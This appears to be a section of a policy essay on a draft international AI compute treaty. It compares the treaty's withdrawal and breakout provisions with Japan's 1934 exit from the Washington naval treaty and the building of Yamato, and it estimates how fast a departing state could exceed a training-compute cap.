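The timetable is fast by treaty standards. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for this part of the draft, allows ten days for an explanation. While inspectors wait to enter a suspected site, officials may watch it and search people and vehicles that leave, but these searches would not stop someone from sending a model out over a network cable.

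The need for consensus is a more serious weakness, because China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. Even if a simple majority could impose penalties, a council of two would need both votes unless the accused had to abstain. The arrangement would work much better against a third country, which would have no vote at first. But if either government refused an inspection, the other would probably take the refusal as a sign of guilt.

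The draft does not grade violations by size either. A run slightly over 10^24 FLOP and a secret project a hundred times larger would both be violations, and the council would decide how to respond to each. Only activities aimed at superintelligence would justify a Protective Action. Except in an emergency, a government would have to try measures such as trade restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council before taking one. It would also have to say publicly what it was attacking and when it would stop, and the other parties would promise not to retaliate.

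The draft also mentions chips that the council could switch off remotely if it could not verify compliance. Switching them off would be quick and far less dangerous than an air strike. But each country would need to trust that the other could not do so alone, and current chips are probably not secure enough for that.

Scher and colleagues cite three precedents for Protective Actions: the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons, but the two countries whose compliance matters most, the United States and China, both have them, so neither could easily threaten to bomb the other's data centres.

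## Japan's withdrawal and how fast a party could exceed the cap

A government that no longer wants to obey a treaty's limits can leave openly instead of cheating. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it was leaving the Washington treaty. *Yamato*, the first battleship it built outside the limits, entered service in December 1941, so the other powers had seven years to prepare. A country that left a compute treaty with its data centres intact could exceed the treaty's cap within hours.

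### The quarrel over the 1930 treaty

Japan's naval planners wanted 70 per cent of American strength in 1922 and got 60. At London in 1930 they asked for 70 per cent again. They got it in light cruisers and destroyers, and got equality in submarines, but they got only 60 per cent of the American tonnage in heavy cruisers, the ships that mattered most to them.

Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi accepted these terms over the objections of Admiral Katō Kanji, the chief of the naval general staff. Katō's supporters, whom historians call the fleet faction, argued that the emperor commanded the navy on the advice of its staff, so a civilian cabinet had no right to decide its size. Their opponents, the treaty faction, thought Japan would lose a shipbuilding race with the United States and was safer if both countries accepted a limit.

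Katō resigned, but within four years his side had won. A nationalist shot Hamaguchi, who died of the wound, in November 1930. Young naval officers murdered another prime minister, Inukai Tsuyoshi, on 15 May 1932. The navy minister, Ōsumi Mineo, then forced leading members of the treaty faction into retirement.

By September 1934 Japan's cabinet had decided to end the Washington treaty and to accept a new one only if it gave every power the same ceiling. In London that October, Yamamoto Isoroku, the chief naval delegate, proposed a "common upper limit" on total tonnage, set as low as possible. He also wanted to abolish or sharply reduce "offensive" ships, mainly battleships, carriers and heavy cruisers. Norman Davis, the chief American delegate, refused. He said Japan had no more reason to feel inferior for having a smaller navy than Americans had for having a smaller army.

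On 29 December 1934, Saito, Japan's ambassador in Washington, delivered notice that the Washington treaty would end after 31 December 1936, the earliest date its terms allowed. *Chronik der Staatsverträge* (1935), a German chronicle of treaties, reprints the notice. In his covering message, *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Saito explained that Japan had wanted all the powers to give notice together but that none had agreed. He also denied any plan to enlarge the navy. According to the Waikato Times' *Washington Treaty* (1934), senior officers in Tokyo had joyfully sent news of the decision by wireless to every squadron and naval base.

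The treaty required a conference within a year of any notice, and the powers met in London in December 1935. Japan repeated its demand for a common upper limit. The British replied that they needed ships in Europe as well as the Pacific, so equal totals would leave them weaker than Japan in Asia. They offered to drop the ratio and let each power declare how much it intended to build over several years, but Japan objected to that too. On 15 January 1936, after the other four delegations had rejected the common limit, the Japanese delegation walked out.

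### Why Japan left

Japanese officials presented the dispute as one of status. Yamamoto complained that the ratio led another country to look down on Japan. Admiral Nomura Kichisaburō, whom American officers considered a moderate, suggested that Japan might be content with a smaller fleet once it had the legal right to an equal one. But Japan rejected the British offer of December 1935, which would have removed the ratio from the treaty. Yamamoto's plan would also have given Japan a large military gain, because the ships he called offensive were the ones the United States would need to fight its way across the Pacific.

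Japan had seized Manchuria in 1931, and the American fleet was one of the main obstacles to further expansion. Grew (1934), the American ambassador in Tokyo, wrote in *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State* that some officers and nationalists wanted to control trade in China, the Philippines and the Dutch East Indies, and eventually to dominate them politically. Tonnage also helps explain why Japan withdrew when it did. By 1934 Japan had nearly reached its tonnage limits, while the United States was far below its own, and that March Congress authorised enough ships to reach them. If the powers had simply extended the treaties, the United States could have kept building but Japan could not.

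But Japan's withdrawal also freed the United States from the limits, and it could build far more ships than Japan. The treaty faction had made this argument in 1930, but by 1934 few people in Tokyo could safely repeat it. Grew described rumoured plots to assassinate ministers, liberals who had become "inarticulate and largely impotent", and diplomats who sided with the military to protect their careers.

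Grew nevertheless predicted that Japan would "under no circumstances invite a race in naval armaments". The army and navy already took about 47 per cent of the national budget, and he expected Japan to compromise once the United States had built up to its treaty limits. He was wrong. The navy had reasons of strategy and status to leave, and the defeat of the treaty faction had removed the people most likely to ask what leaving would cost. A foreign government predicting whether a country will leave a compute cap could make the same mistake by asking only whether that country can afford a race.

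### *Yamato* and the two years' notice

Japanese designers began work on *Yamato* in late 1934, while Yamamoto was negotiating in London. This was legal because the treaty banned only the construction of oversized ships. The designers considered more than twenty designs before settling on the final one in March 1937. The yard laid the keel that November, ten months after the treaties expired, and finished the ship four years later. It had a standard displacement of more than 60,000 tons and carried 18-inch guns.

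The notice period probably delayed *Yamato* very little, because the design was not ready until three months after the period ended. It mainly benefited the other powers by giving them two years of warning, during which no party could lawfully start a new battleship.

Britain used this time fairly well. According to Navy General Board, a naval history website, in January 1936 the government approved a schedule for ten new battleships by 1940–41. Yards laid down the first two, *King George V* and *Prince of Wales*, on 1 January 1937, the day after the treaties expired.

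The United States was slower. Grew had urged it to build up to treaty strength quickly, and in June 1936 Congress paid for work to begin on two battleships. The navy did not lay down the first until October 1937, partly because it could not settle the design until Japan gave its answer on gun size. In January 1939 the US Navy still had fewer carriers, submarines and modern destroyers in service than Japan's.

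Japan revealed nothing in the notice about what it would build. According to a 1936 telegram in State Department records, naval attachés in Tokyo expected Japan to build at least one battleship of up to 50,000 tons, and the Japanese navy intended to keep its construction secret. In January 1937 the American embassy passed on a report of 60,000-ton ships with 18-inch guns, which was almost exactly right, but nobody could confirm it. Once the treaties lapsed, even the routine reports stopped. Britain's navy minister told Parliament in June 1937 that Britain and Japan no longer exchanged any naval information, according to the Evening Post's *Naval Intentions* (1937).

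### The escalator clause in 1938

The negotiators of the 1936 treaty knew that Japan might ignore the treaty's limits, so they included two ways to relax them. The first automatically returned the limit on battleship guns from 14 inches to 16 if Japan did not accept the lower limit. Japan refused it at the end of March 1937, and the Americans gave their new battleships 16-inch guns.

The second was Article 25, the escalator clause (text on NavWeaps). It applied if a country outside the treaty authorised, built or acquired a ship over the limits. A party that wanted to respond had to tell the others exactly how far it meant to exceed the limits, and why. The parties would then consult for three months and try to keep the departure small. After that, each party could exceed the limits as far as its security required.

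In February 1938 the American, British and French governments asked Japan about its naval building plans. Japan refused on 12 February, arguing that sharing information would not lead to fair disarmament unless the powers also limited the size of their fleets. Hansard (1938) records the Foreign Secretary, Anthony Eden, confirming the refusal. It also records members of Parliament asking about reports of 43,000-ton ships, a much less accurate estimate than the embassy's a year earlier.

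Article 25 mentions oversized ships but not a refusal to answer, and France objected on that ground. According to a statement in State Department records, the French embassy's counsellor told the British and Americans that France had been unable to establish that Japan was building above 35,000 tons. Britain and the United States invoked the clause anyway at the end of March. Japan was in fact building above that limit, since *Yamato* had been under construction for nearly five months. Japanese naval circles responded that American escalation would force Japan to build bigger ships and that a weaker navy needed secrecy, according to *Navy Strength*, a New Zealand newspaper report.

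On 30 June the three powers raised the limit to 45,000 tons, and Britain signed a similar protocol with Germany the same day. Hansard records the navy minister, Duff Cooper, saying that Britain had wanted a lower figure and would keep to 40,000 tons for the time being. The clause kept the remaining parties under a common limit for another fourteen months, until war broke out. But they had set that limit without knowing what Japan was building, and *Yamato* exceeded it by more than 15,000 tons.

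### Breakout from a compute cap

Breakout time is how long a state needs, once it stops complying, to exceed the limit in a way that matters. For a battleship it was about four years. For a training run, the formula T = C / (N × P × u) gives the minimum. On 100,000 H100s at 40 per cent of their peak 16-bit speed, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes

10^26 / (100,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4) ≈ 2.5 × 10^6 seconds

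or about 29 days.

If the state has to give up its chips before it leaves but keeps its chip factories, its computing power starts at zero and grows. With m new chips a day, each performing a operations a day, it will have completed ½ × m × a × t² operations after t days. The breakout time is then

t = √(2C / (m × a))

China's chip production gives a realistic value for m. An estimate from early 2026 implied that Chinese factories would make fewer than 500,000 chips comparable to Nvidia's H200 that year, or at most about 1,300 a day. The H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as the H100, so a is about 3.4 × 10^19.

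| What the state has when it leaves | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million H100s | 42 minutes | 3 days | 29 days |
| 100,000 H100s | 7 hours | 29 days | 10 months |
| No chips, but factories making 1,300 a day | 7 days | 67 days | 7 months |

The third row assumes that every chip is put to use on the day it leaves the factory, so the real times would be longer. Even so, a state with working factories and no chips would reach 10^27 FLOP sooner than one with 100,000 chips and no factories. Removing a country's chips therefore achieves much less if its factories keep running. If governments dismantled both, Scher and colleagues think a country might need a decade or more to rebuild.

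The shortest times in the table exaggerate the danger, because a run that barely exceeds a cap of 10^24 FLOP would give a state nothing new. Training DeepSeek's R1 took about four times that much compute. A state that wanted a real lead would need a much larger run, plus months of work on code and data. It could do some of that work before withdrawing, as Japan did with *Yamato*, although the draft by Scher and colleagues bans much of the research involved.

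A notice period alone still gives little protection. Suppose a state with 100,000 usable chips gives a year's notice, obeys the cap until the year is up, and then trains a model with 10^26 FLOP. The training would take about a month. Other states would have a year's warning, compared with the two years the naval powers had, but only about a month to act once training began.

### What the draft treaty requires of a state that leaves

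Scher and colleagues deal with this by making a state remove or disable its AI hardware before it leaves. Under Article XV of their draft, a government may withdraw if extraordinary events have put its country's supreme interests at risk, and must give twelve months' notice. During that year it must send all its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment abroad, to a place the Executive Council approves, or make them permanently unusable. If it tried to build superintelligence after leaving, other states could still use force against it.

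If the Washington treaty had contained such a clause, Japan would have had to sink or hand over its battleships before leaving. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions go beyond anything they readily found in earlier treaties. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days' notice of withdrawal and the Outer Space Treaty requires a year, but a government leaving the Outer Space Treaty does not have to give up its rockets.

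A government that wants to leave the treaty in order to race will probably refuse to ship out its chips. The clause would still be useful, because the refusal would itself be a breach, which inspectors could see months before any forbidden training began. The timetable would have to start early, though, because if the state may keep its chips running until the last month, the other parties won't learn until then whether it means to comply. A better rule would require it to switch off its largest clusters within days of giving notice and then allow the rest of the year to remove them.

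The draft treaty would also stay in force for the other parties after one left, so R Street's warning about partners who remain bound applies better to it than to the 1922 treaty. If the United States gave notice, China would stay bound indefinitely unless it gave notice too, and that notice would take a year to take effect. China would therefore probably give notice at once. Article XV also does not suspend a departing member's seat on the Executive Council, so the United States could help decide where its own chips went.

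Finke's proposal for a fixed-term treaty has a different weakness. Governments would know the expiry date in advance and could plan for it, as the British did for 1 January 1937.

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 and suspended it one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. When it announced its withdrawal again in January 2003, it claimed that only that one day remained. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, and the sanctions that followed did not end its programme. To prevent a party from shortening its notice period this way, a compute treaty could state that a suspended notice lapses and that any new notice starts the full period again.

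### Making breakout slower

Scher and colleagues would let countries keep their chips under inspection. They accept that destroying the chips would lengthen breakout time but doubt that this is worth losing every existing AI service. Keeping chips in a few monitored sites mainly provides warning. It could also add some delay if the chips were linked only by slow connections that hamper ordinary training. A departing state would then have to install new network equipment, although it could stockpile the parts in advance.

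But the sites stand on national territory, so a government could expel the inspectors and seize the chips in an afternoon. The times in the table would then apply. Scher and Thiergart discuss putting each chip in an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. A government could still practise on spare chips until it found a way in, and accidental triggers would be expensive.

Hardware locks would work no matter who controls the building. Scher and colleagues suggest, as an option outside their main draft, that new chips could need regular approval from several governments to keep working. If a state left, the others would stop renewing its licences, and it could compute only until the current ones expired. On 100,000 chips, licences would have to last less than 29 days to prevent a run of 10^26 FLOP, and less than seven hours to prevent a run of 10^24 FLOP. With licences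 that short, a diplomatic quarrel or a failed connection could shut down hospitals and banks that rely on AI. Older chips would not have the locks, and a state that made its own chips could leave them out.

Another of their options is to put important data centres in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy the chips if their owner left the treaty. This would keep the owner's government from seizing the chips, but both rivals would have to trust the host country. Armed forces would be especially reluctant to run their systems abroad.

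China's chip industry limits how well all of these measures would work. The Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC design and manufacture AI chips, respectively, so China would not depend on Taiwanese factories after leaving the treaty. China's output in 2026 was small compared with a world stock of about 20 million chips, but as the table shows, even that output would support a large training run within months. Inspectors would have to watch the Chinese factories as closely as the data centres, and the treaty would have to specify what happened to those factories on the day China gave notice of withdrawal.

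Governments could also agree in advance how to respond to a notice, as the naval powers did in the escalator clause. The clause's three months of consultation were short compared with the four years needed to build a battleship, but 100,000 chips could complete three runs of 10^26 FLOP in three months. Export bans and shutdowns would therefore have to be ready before the notice arrived and take effect automatically.

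An escalator clause that raised the cap for everyone would suit a treaty meant to preserve a balance of power, but not the one Scher and colleagues want. A larger British battleship could help offset *Yamato*. If superintelligence is as dangerous as they believe, though, a second country building it would only add to the danger.

### A cap that preserves a lead

A single cap on the size of a training run avoids the kind of ratio that Japan's navy campaigned against, but it could still preserve one country's lead. The United States has more chips and better models than China, and the draft by Scher and colleagues would let existing models stay in use. The draft would also ban research into better AI chips and better ways of making them. Chinese manufacturers are behind TSMC, and the ban would prohibit them from doing research to catch up.

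Many Americans would see the same treaty as a concession to China. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among its drawbacks, because a country that is ahead gives up more by stopping. Opinion divided the same way in 1930, when most American naval officers thought the London treaty endangered their country and Katō's supporters thought it endangered Japan. Officials on both sides can believe they lost even when a treaty is fair.

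The strength of the grievance would depend on what else the treaty limited. With a low cap and no limit on chips, China could train new models as large as any new American ones, and would mainly resent the older ones it could not match. If the treaty also capped each country's stock of chips, the negotiators would have to write down a number for each country. Numbers based on current stocks would give China a ratio much worse than Japan's 60 per cent, while equal numbers would require American companies to give up most of their chips. Britain's experience in 1935 suggests that omitting the ratio from the text would not help much once a government had taught its public to resent it.

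In 1922 the United States and Britain agreed not to fortify many of their Pacific islands in return for Japan accepting a lower ratio. That promise lapsed with the treaty, but the prospect of losing it did not keep Japan in. A comparable offer to China might be a guaranteed supply of advanced chips for permitted uses in monitored data centres. This would give China a reason to stay, but it would also put more chips on Chinese territory and so shorten the time China would need to exceed the cap.
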